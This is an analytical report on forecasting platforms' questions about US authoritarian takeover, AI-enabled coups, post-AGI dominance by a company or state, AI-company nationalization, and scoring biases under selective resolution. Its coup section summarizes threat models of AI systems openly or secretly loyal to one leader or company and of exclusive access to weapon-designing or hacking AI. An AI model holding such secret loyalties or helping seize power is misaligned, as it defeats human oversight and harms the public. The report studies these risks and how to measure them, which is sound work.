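A commenter who had once been Manifold's top-ranked trader called the October collection's forecasts "very biased" and the odds misleading. They mainly objected that the criteria differed greatly from how an ordinary reader would understand the questions. They added that traders have little reason to tie up money for years to correct a small error. In response, the post's author added questions from other platforms and moved a disclaimer to the top, but argued that these were still among the only public forecasts with numbers. Another commenter agreed about Manifold but said that Metaculus had such problems much less often, so readers shouldn't dismiss the whole collection.

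The former top trader proposed asking, as a cleaner test, whether Trump would be president on March 1, 2029 without a constitutional amendment. They expected such a market to trade below 5%, close to the 3% on Metaculus. They thought a third term won fairly after a proper amendment would not be undemocratic, although the "end of Democracy" market counts it as a qualifying event. Someone replied that legal procedure can itself produce tyranny, citing the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government legislate without parliament.

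They also suggested asking whether at least four people on a list of ten would be in prison or murdered by the end of 2028. A list like that is easy to check, but another commenter pointed out that it isn't obvious anyone could have named the right ten people in advance in countries that did become autocracies.

Another of Manifold's leading forecasters, who trades as Semiotic Rivalry, said they would put an authoritarian takeover above 5% only if the administration openly disobeyed the Supreme Court or, at the very least, abolished the Senate filibuster. They noted that the court had stopped Trump from firing a Federal Reserve governor, and that Americans who talked of dictatorship were not moving abroad. Others replied that work and language make it hard to emigrate. The commenter who relayed these arguments was more worried about the military, citing the dismissal of senior officers and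 military lawyers and the use of troops inside the country. They thought a coup was very unlikely, but that one would probably start with loyal forces, such as some states' National Guards, taking control of an election while the rest of the military struggled to coordinate a response.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the gap between 3% and 48%, because the sceptics were mostly rejecting a high chance of dictatorship, and several of the higher numbers were for outcomes short of dictatorship.

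### Specifying an AI-enabled coup

None of these questions mentions AI, and no question on Metaculus, Manifold or RAND's platform appears to require that a coup be carried out using AI. Manifold's *Will there be a coup attempt against Donald Trump*, at 21% with 11 traders, covers any serious effort to seize the federal executive by force. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* names AI as the cause of an event other than a coup.

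Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three risk factors that such a question would have to capture, and a coup might combine all of them. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. First, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader, who would then need far fewer human supporters. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, a company's chief executive might order its AI workforce to build these loyalties into each new generation of AI until one generation controlled military robots. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI capable of designing weapons, breaking into military systems or planning a takeover.

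A question about coups must first specify who seizes power. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. RAND bases its definition on one by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who count only attempts by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus". Under that definition, an AI company's chief executive who seized the government with secretly loyal robots would not have carried out a coup. RAND counts takeovers by outsiders, but only if they support someone inside the state. A question about AI-enabled coups would need to drop that requirement. It would also need a rule for a president who uses loyal AI for surveillance and censorship and gradually escapes all control, since RAND excludes legal changes that merely weaken democracy.

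A workable test of AI's role in a coup would list the tasks that AI must have performed and the evidence that would prove it. A question about whether the coup would have failed without AI couldn't be resolved, because nobody can rerun the coup. Asking whether the plotters used AI at all is too broad, since they might have used a chatbot to draft a speech. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* avoids both problems in a question about aggression between countries by requiring a state to act "explicitly due to" another's progress in AI. That wording is less suited to coups, because governments often announce why they are threatening someone, while plotters have good reason to hide their methods.

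| Risk factor | Likely plotter | What AI must have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Head of state or senior officer | Held key sites, or kept other forces away, on illegal orders | Footage, procurement records, testimony from officers |
| Secret loyalty | Head of an AI company | Acted for the plotters while appearing to serve the state | Examination of the model, its training data and its code |
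| Exclusive access | Company executives or officials | Built weapons or hacked military systems for the plotters | Usage logs, whistleblowers, foreign intelligence |

Forethought does not propose these tests. Some would be easier to check than others. Journalists could film robots surrounding a parliament, but proving that an AI system had a secret loyalty would require access to systems that the new rulers controlled.

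Splitting the question in two would help. The first question would be whether anyone had illegally seized a national government, which foreign news organisations could settle within days. The second would be a conditional question on whether AI performed one of the listed tasks. It would be annulled if no seizure took place, and would otherwise allow several years for investigation. Multiplying the two forecasts would give the chance of an AI-enabled coup, if investigators could find out what AI had done. If they could prove its role in only one case in five, a true 5% chance of such a coup would mean only a 1% chance that both questions resolved Yes.

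## Questions about one company or state dominating after AGI

Metaculus has a series of questions about what the world will look like five years after AGI arrives. Some are about power, including whether a single company will dominate the world economy.

### The "Five Years After AGI" series

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) opened on July 22 with an experimental "Focus Week", when users could forecast, comment and add their own questions. It has 33 questions, on subjects including power, poverty, energy use and mind uploading. The introduction raises the possibility that AGI companies will hold much or even all of the power after AGI.

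Will Aldred, who worked at Metaculus at the time and posts there as will_aldred, announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. He thought the leaders of AGI companies were happy to talk about scientific advances but "deliberately vague" about how much power they would have. He would basically defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitical questions, but on certain long-term ones he wanted to know how forecasters had reasoned before giving their numbers much weight, so he urged them to write comments. By November 2025, his question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) had 20 comments, but his question about democracy had none.

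Unless a question states otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This lets people who expect extinction take part. Aldred put his probability of doom at around 60%, but he believed it was worth planning now for futures in which humanity survives.

### A company's economic and military power

On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), the community prediction was 7% in October 2024, with 32 forecasters. It was still 7% that winter, with 54 forecasters, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2% to 16%. The prediction fell to 3% in July 2025, with 58 forecasters, and was 6% by November, with 70.

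These movements are too small to interpret. Under Metaculus's weighting, the newest 12 of 70 forecasts carry about 57% of the total weight, so the 12 people who joined between July and November could have doubled the median on their own.

A minority of forecasters gave probabilities much higher than the median. In October 2024 the mean on Metaculus was 14.1%, twice the median. If all 32 forecasts counted equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 21%.

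The title does not define "dominate". On a strict reading, the company would have to produce more than half of the world's output. The series' growth forecast suggests that this would be hard. In October 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus expected the world economy to grow by 7.4% a year, which would make it 43% larger after five years. If one new company produced all of the extra output, it would account for 30% of the economy. At the upper quartile for growth, 11.6% a year, it would account for 42%. To pass half, the company would have to displace existing producers, or the economy would have to grow faster than most of the forecasters expected. A looser definition, such as control over a technology that every other business needs, would be much easier to meet.

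The Metaculus forecast for military power began higher, at 10% in early 2025 with 55 forecasters, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 5% to 26%. By November it had fallen to 6% with 59 forecasters. A company can have one kind of power without the other. The British East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India while producing a small part of the world's goods. A company with robots guarding its data centres might count as a military power on a generous reading, but a stricter one would require forces that could hold off a state. If both 6% forecasts are right, the chance that a company will have at least one kind of power is between 6% and 12%, depending on how often the two occur together.

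### What the 13% for democracy measures

The question *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* stood at 13% with 36 forecasters in November 2025. Metaculus labels this figure an "estimate", whereas it uses "chance" for yes-or-no questions, and gives it a range of 8.2% to 25.3% where it lists the question beside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024). The 13% is therefore a forecast of how much of something there will be, not the probability that democracy will survive. An earlier forecast, from 31 people on will_aldred's question, had a similar median of 13.5% and a wider range of 8.1% to 33.7%.

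The number fits the share of the world's people who live in liberal democracies, though the title doesn't name the quantity. A related Metaculus question gives that population as 1.047 billion in 2023, about 13% of humanity, and the forecast for 2032 is 1.15 billion. The series' median forecast for the human population five years after AGI is 8.79 billion, and 13% of that is 1.14 billion. On broader measures of democracy, 13% would be a steep fall from 2025, when V-Dem put the share of people living in democracies at 26% and EIU put it at 45%.

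If this reading is right, the forecasters expected AGI to leave the liberal-democratic share about where it was in 2023. V-Dem has since stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, which cut the share to about 7%, so a forecast of 13% would now imply a strong recovery. A global dictatorship would bring the share close to zero, and forecasters gave only a 25% chance to anything below 8.2%.

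### From a conditional forecast to an overall probability

The 6% for economic dominance applies only to futures in which AGI arrives and humanity survives it. To get the overall probability, the forecaster has to multiply by the chance of reaching those futures:

P(AGI and dominance) = P(AGI by the date) × P(no extinction, given AGI) × P(dominance, given AGI and no extinction).

If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, it does so in 500 of 1,000 possible futures. The series' forecast of extinction within five years of AGI was 1% in October 2026, so humanity survives in 495 of those 500. One company dominates in 6% of the 495, or about 30. The overall probability is therefore about 3%, half the 6% shown on the website.

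If someone gave extinction a 60% chance, 200 futures would remain instead of 495, with dominance in 12 of them, or 1.2% overall. That person could still agree with the crowd's 6%, because the conditional forecast does not depend on how likely survival is.

Multiplying medians from separate questions gives only a rough estimate, because the same people didn't answer every question and their answers to one may be correlated with their answers to another. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving in time and dominance a 12% chance if it does, because she expects rapid progress to give the leader a large advantage. Another gives AGI a 10% chance and dominance no chance even if AGI arrives. Their average answers are 50% and 6%, which multiply to 3%. But her overall probability of dominance is 10.8% and his is zero, so the average is 5.4%.

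Conditional forecasts also do not measure cause and effect. The 12 forecasters on one Metaculus conditional question expected AI to become able to develop AI software in July 2028 if the US restricted computing power before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. They may have thought that restrictions would delay AI by 15 months, or that restrictions were more likely if AI was progressing slowly anyway. The US did not impose any restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast.

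Annulment does not by itself spoil the incentive for honesty. Let c be the chance that the condition is met, and S(y) the score a forecaster then expects for reporting y. An annulled question earns nothing, so the expected score overall is

c × S(y) + (1 − c) × 0 = c × S(y).

The report that maximizes S(y) also maximizes c × S(y), so under a proper scoring rule the forecaster should still report their true conditional belief. A low c just makes careful work less worthwhile. The argument requires annulment to depend only on whether AGI arrives in time, not on who is in power afterwards.

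### Whether AGI will arrive in time

The power questions close and are scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2036. AGI's fifth anniversary can fall within that window only if AGI arrives by January 1, 2031. For most of the series' existence, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* thought this unlikely. That question has about 1,900 forecasters.

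| Forecast as of | Median date for general AI | Fifth anniversary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Metaculus) | June 2033 | June 2038 |
| June 2026 (Metaculus) | February 2033 | February 2038 |
| October 2026 (Metaculus) | November 8, 2030 | November 8, 2035 |
| Late 2026, after November 10 (Metaculus) | April 29, 2030 | April 29, 2035 |

If AGI arrives on the median date forecast in October 2026, the anniversary falls 54 days before the questions close. Forecasters that month gave AGI only slightly better than even odds of arriving in time, and their upper quartile was October 2036, after the questions will have closed. In October 2025 the lower quartile was October 2028 and the median was June 2033, so a straight line between them gives about a 37% chance of AGI by the start of 2031. At the time, the forecast on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2%.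 Multiplying the 37% by the 98% chance of avoiding extinction and the 6% for dominance gives about 2.2% overall. The later 3% combines a new date for AGI with a dominance forecast made almost a year before. Forecasters who now expect AGI two or three years sooner might also have changed their minds about dominance.

The series' introduction has a rule for extinction but none for AGI that arrives too late. Metaculus usually annuls a question when its condition isn't met. If administrators did that here, the 6% would apply only to AGI that arrives by the start of 2031. They could also keep the questions open longer, which would include slower routes to AGI. Resolving the questions No would be the worst choice, because forecasters who expected it would have reason to multiply their forecasts by the chance that AGI arrives in time. Someone who thought the conditional chance was 6% would then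 enter about 2%, and a 6% forecast on the website would imply a conditional chance of more than 16%.

The definition of AGI matters as much as the deadline. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria for general AI. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and human judges ask difficult questions to try to unmask it. It also has to average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, pass a programming test and, given suitable robotic hardware, assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. An AI that could do almost all office work but couldn't assemble the model car would not count, so its owner could come to dominate the economy before the five years began. A separate question on "weakly general" AI had a median of September 3, 2027, as of October 2026. If the five years started then, the anniversary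 would come more than three years before the deadline.

A developer could also keep AGI secret. On a Metaculus question listed beside Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), 65 forecasters estimated how long the first AGI will have been online before its public debut, as later determined by historians. The median was 1,334 hours (about 56 days), and the upper quartile was nearly eight months. If the five-year period in the dominance questions starts at the announcement, a company could use the time before it to build a lead that would be measured only five years later.

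### When a government takes control of an AI company

Nationalization could stop a company's executives from becoming too powerful, but it could also give a head of state the AI systems needed to rule without much human support. No forecast of nationalization distinguishes between these two outcomes.

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) has a deadline at the end of 2028 but closes to new forecasts a year earlier, so forecasts cannot reflect events in 2028. Manifold has several markets with different definitions of control. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers federal "ownership or control" of a leading laboratory. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires direct managerial authority that is dominant but need not be complete, and counts state governments as well as the federal one. *Will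 the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* includes the power to override the board on core decisions. The most detailed criteria are in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which distinguishes "hard" from "soft" nationalization. Kalshi has a real-money contract on whether the government will take "operational control" of a private AI company or project, according to the market-analysis site Octagon AI.

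| Event | Deadline | Source and date | Forecast | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any US AI company or project | End of 2028 | Metaculus, late 2025 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| The same | End of 2028 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 23% | 111 forecasters |
| Ownership or control of a major lab | End of 2028 | Manifold, September 2025 | 23% | 9 traders |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company | January 1, 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 78% | 9 traders |
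| Hard nationalization of any frontier company | January 1, 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 47% | 9 traders |
| Control of Anthropic or its technologies | End of 2029 | Manifold, April 2026 | 23% | 23 traders |
| Functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | Manifold, April 2026 | 14% | 4 traders |
| Operational control of a private company or project | End of 2029 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI, spring 2026 | 40% | 419 contracts |

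Hard nationalization requires the federal government to acquire a majority of the ownership and votes, or to exercise comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and classifying the company's research. Soft nationalization requires at least one measure in two of three categories: management, operations and finance. The market would resolve Yes if the government placed permanent liaisons with broad oversight authority inside a company and imposed cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's own, which most people would call regulation. The executives would still run the company and could use it to gain power, so the 78% is a poor guide to how likely state control is.

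The financial category has become less hypothetical. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on proposals for the US government to take stakes in AI companies, as it had already done with the chipmaker Intel. A stake alone would count only if it gave the government more than 25% of the voting shares or special shares with veto rights. Mandatory profit-sharing would count even if the company made no profit. OpenAI's internal documents, for example, projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

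The 47% for hard nationalization is difficult to reconcile with the 20% on Metaculus, because majority ownership is a stronger condition than control. The Manifold market runs for a year longer, but that would raise 20% only to about 25% if the annual risk stayed constant. A better explanation is that few people have traded on the Manifold market. Its total volume was 8,174 units of play money in September 2025, the same as on Manifold in June. The market's creator had also put in large subsidies, which make traders spend more to move a price, so with little trading the prices can stay close to where they started.

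The Kalshi price is not much more reliable. It fell from 43% to 34% on April 16, 2026 and returned to 43% two days later, with no obvious news to explain either move. Each contract pays at most a dollar, so 419 of them represent very little money. The Metaculus forecast is the most useful of these numbers because it has the most participants and has moved only slightly, though the question's title doesn't define "control".

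### Who builds the first AGI

A government could build AGI itself instead of taking over a company. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) covers whether that group will be part of a government project. The community prediction was 10% with 90 forecasters and 11% with 97 in October 2026. A related Metaculus question about a "nationalized organization" stood at 12% with 69 forecasters in December 2024. On Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, 60 traders gave a government or coalition of governments a 9% chance in November 2025. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, that market will resolve in favour of whoever has made the most progress.

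Participants in a workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, gave much higher estimates. They estimated the chance that a US government-led project would be first to build a very advanced AI, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* reports averages of 28% among forecasters and 40% among subject-matter experts.

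Much of the gap may come from what counts as a government project. Workshop participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium and 9% to a single private contractor, and in both cases private companies could do most of the work. The other routes, a government laboratory (4%), a nationalized company (4%) and legal compulsion of a company (3%), add up to 11%, the same as the Metaculus forecast. The match could be a coincidence, since the conditions differ, but the two groups might agree about direct state control and disagree only about partnerships. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a US government-led project if one succeeded.

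Partnerships could also explain an apparent conflict between forecasts on Metaculus. In October 2026, 91 forecasters expected someone to launch a project toward AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes by February 2028, more than two and a half years before the median date for general AI. Yet forecasters gave only an 11% chance that AGI would come from a government project, and 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that it would come from a for-profit corporation. All three forecasts could be right if a government paid companies to build AGI, or if it started its own project but a company reached AGI first.

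Building AGI first doesn't guarantee dominance. In October 2025, 58 Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet a 33% chance of being first, OpenAI 23% and Anthropic 18%, which suggests that rivals would be close behind the winner. If only the first developer could dominate, and it had an 87% chance of being a for-profit corporation, a 6% chance of company dominance would imply that a corporation that built AGI first had about a 1 in 15 chance of dominating the world economy.

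### Forms of dominance without a question

None of these questions separates a company from the people who run it. If an AI company dominated the world economy, the question would resolve Yes whether power within the company was spread among shareholders, directors and employees or held by a chief executive and a few allies, which is far closer to dictatorship. A question about who holds most of the votes could be resolved from company filings, but filings would not show control that a small group might gain by being the only people able to give orders to the most capable AI systems.

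Some question writers have set aside topics like this because nobody could resolve them cleanly. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) marks some of its proposals as possibly unresolvable and suggests paying an experienced forecasting group, such as Samotsvety, to estimate them anyway. That would produce an estimate of the likelihood of control by a small group, although nobody could later check it in the usual way.

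Because of the word "single", the question would also resolve No if two or three AI companies divided the world economy between them and fixed prices, wages and access to computing power. The same might happen if a company and a government ruled together, with neither able to act alone.

There is no question about one state dominating, even though some researchers argue that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Difficulty of resolution can't explain the gap, because existing international statistics could resolve a question on whether any country will produce more than half of world output five years after AGI. A country also starts much closer to that threshold than a company does. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it captured all the growth in the series' median forecast, its share would reach about 48% in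 five years.

The question in the series closest to this topic appears to be will_aldred's, on whether AGI will undermine nuclear deterrence. The forecast was 30% in October 2025. If one state could destroy or intercept all its rivals' nuclear weapons, it might be able to dictate terms to them. But deterrence would also fail if several states developed reliable missile defences at about the same time, in which case no single state would dominate.

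## When a takeover would stop the question from being settled

If humans are extinct five years after AGI, nobody will be left to resolve the Metaculus question about it. In October 2026, its 168 forecasters collectively put the chance at 1%. Anyone who enters a high probability will lose points if humanity survives, and can never gain any by being right.

People would survive a takeover, but the question might never be resolved honestly. New rulers could shut down the platform, threaten the resolver or take control of the democracy index the question relies on. Each of these leads to selective resolution, meaning the question is less likely to be settled truthfully if the event happens than if it doesn't. Even if the question is resolved honestly, a prize might be worthless under the new regime.

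When a takeover would stop a question from being settled, whether the question resolves depends on its answer, unlike when it is annulled because AGI hasn't arrived. This can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. The problem is mildest when the takeover is limited to one country. Foreign journalists could report Madagascar's coup whatever its new rulers wanted, and EIU, which rates American democracy, is based in London. If one regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign journalists to report on it.

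### The best forecast when some answers go missing

The derivation below is this report's own. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an earlier post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the same formula for bets that human extinction would cancel.

Let p be the forecaster's true belief that the event will happen. Let a be the chance that the question resolves truthfully if it does, and b the chance that it resolves truthfully if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports y scores S(y, 1) after a Yes, S(y, 0) after a No, and nothing if the question never resolves. The expected score is

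p × a × S(y, 1) + (1 − p) × b × S(y, 0).

Write Z for pa + (1 − p)b, the total chance that the question resolves, and r for pa/Z. The expected score then becomes

Z × [r × S(y, 1) + (1 − r) × S(y, 0)].

The part in square brackets is what a forecaster would expect if they believed the probability was r. Under a proper scoring rule it is highest when y = r, and Z does not depend on the report. The best report is therefore

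r = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a takeover is 10% likely, that only one takeover in five would leave anyone able to resolve the question honestly, and that the question is certain to resolve correctly if no takeover happens. In 1,000 possible futures, a takeover happens in 100, and the question resolves Yes in 20 of those. It resolves No in the 900 without a takeover. The forecaster is scored in only 920 futures, and the question resolves Yes in 2.2% of them, so 2.2% is the best forecast to report.

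Readers have to invert the formula to recover what forecasters believe. If every forecaster followed it with these values of a and b, a displayed 6% would mean a belief of about 24%. The conversion also works on a median, because a higher belief always produces a higher report.

| a divided by b | Best report for someone who believes 10% | Belief behind a report of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
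| 0.5 | 5.3% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 56% |
| 0 | 0% | Cannot be recovered |

The values a and b affect the best report only through their ratio. If a platform has an even chance of going bankrupt before the deadline regardless of who is in power, a and b both halve, and forecasters still do best by reporting their true probability. The bottom row covers extinction, where the best report is zero for everyone who isn't certain it will happen.

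The right ratio is a guess, and it differs between questions. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a 6% chance of one company dominating the world economy, based on 70 forecasters. That figure probably needs little correction, since such a company would have no obvious reason to stop four in five honest resolutions. For one government ruling 80% of the world, a is an average over good and bad governments. If there is a 30% chance that such a government would be totalitarian, and only a totalitarian one would stop four in five honest resolutions, a is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The 7% that Metaculus showed in October 2025, based on 147 forecasters, would then imply a belief of about 9%.

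The distortion can also push forecasts up. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, but a No would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care. If a No is worth a fifth as much to him as a Yes, the formula turns a 10% belief into a 36% report. Many coup questions are similar, because a coup can settle them within days, but they can resolve No only at the deadline.

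### When the answer is wrong

A regime might prefer a false No to no answer at all. Let f be the chance that the event happens and the resolver, under pressure, still declares No. More exactly, f applies only to futures in which the event happens, as a does. The best report becomes

r = pa / (p(a + f) + (1 − p)b).

A forecaster who thinks a takeover is 10% likely should report 2.2% if the four-fifths of takeovers that don't resolve the question Yes leave it open, and 2.0% if they lead to a false No. The difference is much larger when a takeover looks likely. A forecaster who is 90% sure should report 64% in the first case but only 18% in the second. If false No resolutions are expected, even a forecaster who is certain of a takeover should report only 20%, so the displayed forecast could stay low even when everyone can see a takeover happening.

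False answers would also damage the platform's track record. An unresolved question leaves a visible gap in the record, but a false No lowers the scores of the people who gave the warning and makes it look as if forecasters exaggerate the risk of dictatorship.

Resolvers can miss evidence that a question should resolve Yes even when nobody is coercing them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, runs a Metaculus tournament on 39 possible threats to it. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events still being tracked for 2025–2026 had already happened. The questions on two of those events resolved only after AI forecasting systems pointed to the evidence. One event was a former vice admiral's candidacy for Congress, which she filed on January 20, 2026, too soon after her active service. The systems flagged it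 in July, and Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 7% when the question resolved.

In the same tournament, Metaculus annulled a question about mergers approved after payments to groups linked to the president, partly because the answer depended on information that the government doesn't publish. Metaculus also mistakenly resolved a question about troops in American cities as Yes, then annulled and relaunched it. An authoritarian government would keep more information secret, and fewer people would be willing to report a mistake.

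An attacker could also manipulate the forecast rather than the answer. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, imagines a hundred partisans joining Metaculus to enter extreme forecasts. Metaculus told him that its security was good and that medians resist such attacks better than means do, but he was still disappointed to have to rely on one central site.

### When traders lose their stakes

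In a prediction market, the effect also depends on what the exchange does with traders' money when a question goes unresolved. If it refunds everyone, the fair price of a Yes contract is r, or 2.2 cents in the example.

The LessWrong post illustrates the effect of refunds with a contract that pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6 but is cancelled and refunded if it lands on 1. The contract is worth 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. The post's estimates of the effect on real-world contracts are much smaller. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could delay AGI and so make extinction less likely that year, but on the post's rough assumptions this raises the fair price of a contract on an invasion only from 9 cents to 9.27. Selective resolution has a large effect on prices only if the forecast event would itself prevent many of the payouts.

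Now suppose the new regime seizes the exchange's funds. A Yes contract pays out in 2% of futures, so the trader in the example would pay at most 2 cents for it. A No contract pays out in 90% of futures, so she would pay at most 90 cents for it and would buy it only when Yes trades at 10 cents or more. She would not trade when Yes is between 2 and 10 cents. This 8-cent gap equals the 8% chance that the question never resolves, 1 − Z. If all traders shared her beliefs, none would have a reason to move a price that was inside the gap.

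Winnings can also lose their value. An Australian commenter on the LessWrong post hesitated to bet on nuclear war because most markets pay in US dollars, which might be worth much less than Australian ones afterwards. Someone who expected to flee a dictatorship might instead pay extra for a contract that paid out when they needed the money.

One objection is that traders needn't wait for the question to resolve. If fear of a coup raises the price of Yes from 5 to 40 cents, an early buyer can sell and withdraw the money while the exchange still works. But whoever buys at 40 cents must expect either an honest resolution or another buyer, so resale works only while some traders trust the exchange to survive. Resale helps most in a slow takeover that people can see coming.

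### Whether forecasters respond to the incentive

Some forecasters know about the incentive. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted a Metaculus user who called forecasting the lowest possible probability the "optimal strategy" on extinction by 2100. The commenter described the remark as "pseudo humorous" and thought that some forecasters took such remarks seriously.

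One reply estimated the chance that the strategy would benefit the user by multiplying a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive then, and a 15% chance that a living user still cares. The result is about one in 10,000, which even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh. According to the replies, the incentive might still have some force over shorter periods. The period is shorter for will_aldred's question about extinction after AGI, which closes in 2036, when most of its forecasters should still be around if humanity is.

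The most worried forecasters are the most tempted to understate the risk. If humanity survives, a forecaster who enters 0.1% on Metaculus instead of their true belief gains only 1.3 Baseline points if that belief is 1%, but 15 if it is 10%.

Many forecasters clearly do not enter the minimum probability, despite the incentive to do so. In October 2024, will_aldred's extinction question had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1.0% but a mean of 13.2%. If all the forecasts counted equally, the upper half averaged at least 25%. The gap was even wider in January 2025 on Metaculus's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, where 44 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. The crowd has also responded to events. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Metaculus's skill-weighted forecast of near-extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 1.56% in June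 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. It would hardly have moved if everyone had been entering the minimum.

A comparison with another group of forecasters gives a rough test. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a 2022 tournament that rewarded long-range forecasts differently. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of a catastrophe, which roughly means the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. In October 2025, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters also gave extinction a 1% chance on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), but 413 of them gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within five years.

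 The 33% comes from a separate question, and those 413 people need not have answered the one on extinction.

Metaculus forecasters were therefore far more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the outcome that would leave someone alive to resolve the question, but the two groups agreed about extinction. Selective resolution would produce this pattern, but so would Metaculus forecasters expecting humanity to survive most plagues and wars. The two sets of forecasts were also made about three years apart.

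Forecasters might ignore the incentive for good reasons. Metaculus doesn't take bets, asks users for their true beliefs, and lets them argue in public about one another's reasoning. On the Manifold market *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, the creator argues that people already have a very strong reason to be accurate if accuracy could help avert the disaster. That applies to takeovers too, provided someone who could prevent one reads the forecast.

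*Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that Manifold traders have an incentive to bet No on extinction because a Yes bet can never pay out. But a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* thinks that such markets work as "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money). If so, prices reflect the opinions of whoever is willing to spend the most mana.

No published experiment appears to have varied a question's chance of being resolved and compared forecasters' answers. Until one does, the formula is better for judging which forecasts are most exposed to this bias than for correcting them. Applying it to every displayed forecast would overcorrect, since many forecasters seem to report what they believe.

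### Other faults in the scoring

Sempere and Lawsen found several other ways in which platforms rewarded bad forecasts. In the most striking case, on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, someone who thought an event was 10% likely could do best by reporting 74%.

Their example is an event that will either happen in the first two weeks or not at all, on a question that can resolve No only after a year. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier penalties over the time the question was open. The first two weeks therefore made up the whole score after an early Yes, but only 2/52 of it after a No. Setting a = 1 and b = 2/52 in the formula for selective resolution gives the same 74%.

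The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during the original government-funded tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed. Metaculus already avoided the problem in 2021 by giving less weight to questions that resolve early.

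Prizes for the top few places caused a different distortion. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one of 31 players knew the true probability distributions. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers. The incentive to distort a single answer shrank considerably after about ten questions, and Metaculus' shared prizes weaken it further.

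Metaculus has also partly fixed a scoring flaw that rewarded people for answering without thinking. *Mantic Monday* explains that under the old rule, forecasters could gain points on some questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Baseline scores are now negative for a forecast on the wrong side of 50%. But forecasters can still be rewarded for copying the crowd. Anyone who enters the average of everyone else's probabilities gets a logarithmic score at least as good as the others' average score, and so a Peer score of zero or more. Copied forecasts make the median slower to react to news.

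Comparative scores also discourage people from sharing what they know. In 2021, eight of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster said they commented less because it was better for them not to share. Peer scores keep that incentive. This is especially harmful for questions about takeovers, because readers have few resolved cases to judge the forecasters by and need to see their reasoning.

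### The cost of waiting

Real-money markets also usually make unlikely events look more likely than they are. A commenter on *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* gives the example of a contract that trades at 5 cents when the true chance is 1%. A trader who buys No pays 95 cents and expects to get back 99 cents after four years, a return of about 1% a year. A savings account might pay more, so nobody corrects the price.

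The uncorrected error can be much larger. If traders want 4% a year, they need their money to grow by 17% over four years. If the true chance is 1%, buying No becomes attractive only when Yes trades above 15 cents, and buying Yes only when it trades below 0.9 cents. Any price between those two can persist, and nearly all of that range is above 1%. For very likely events, the same effect leaves prices too low.

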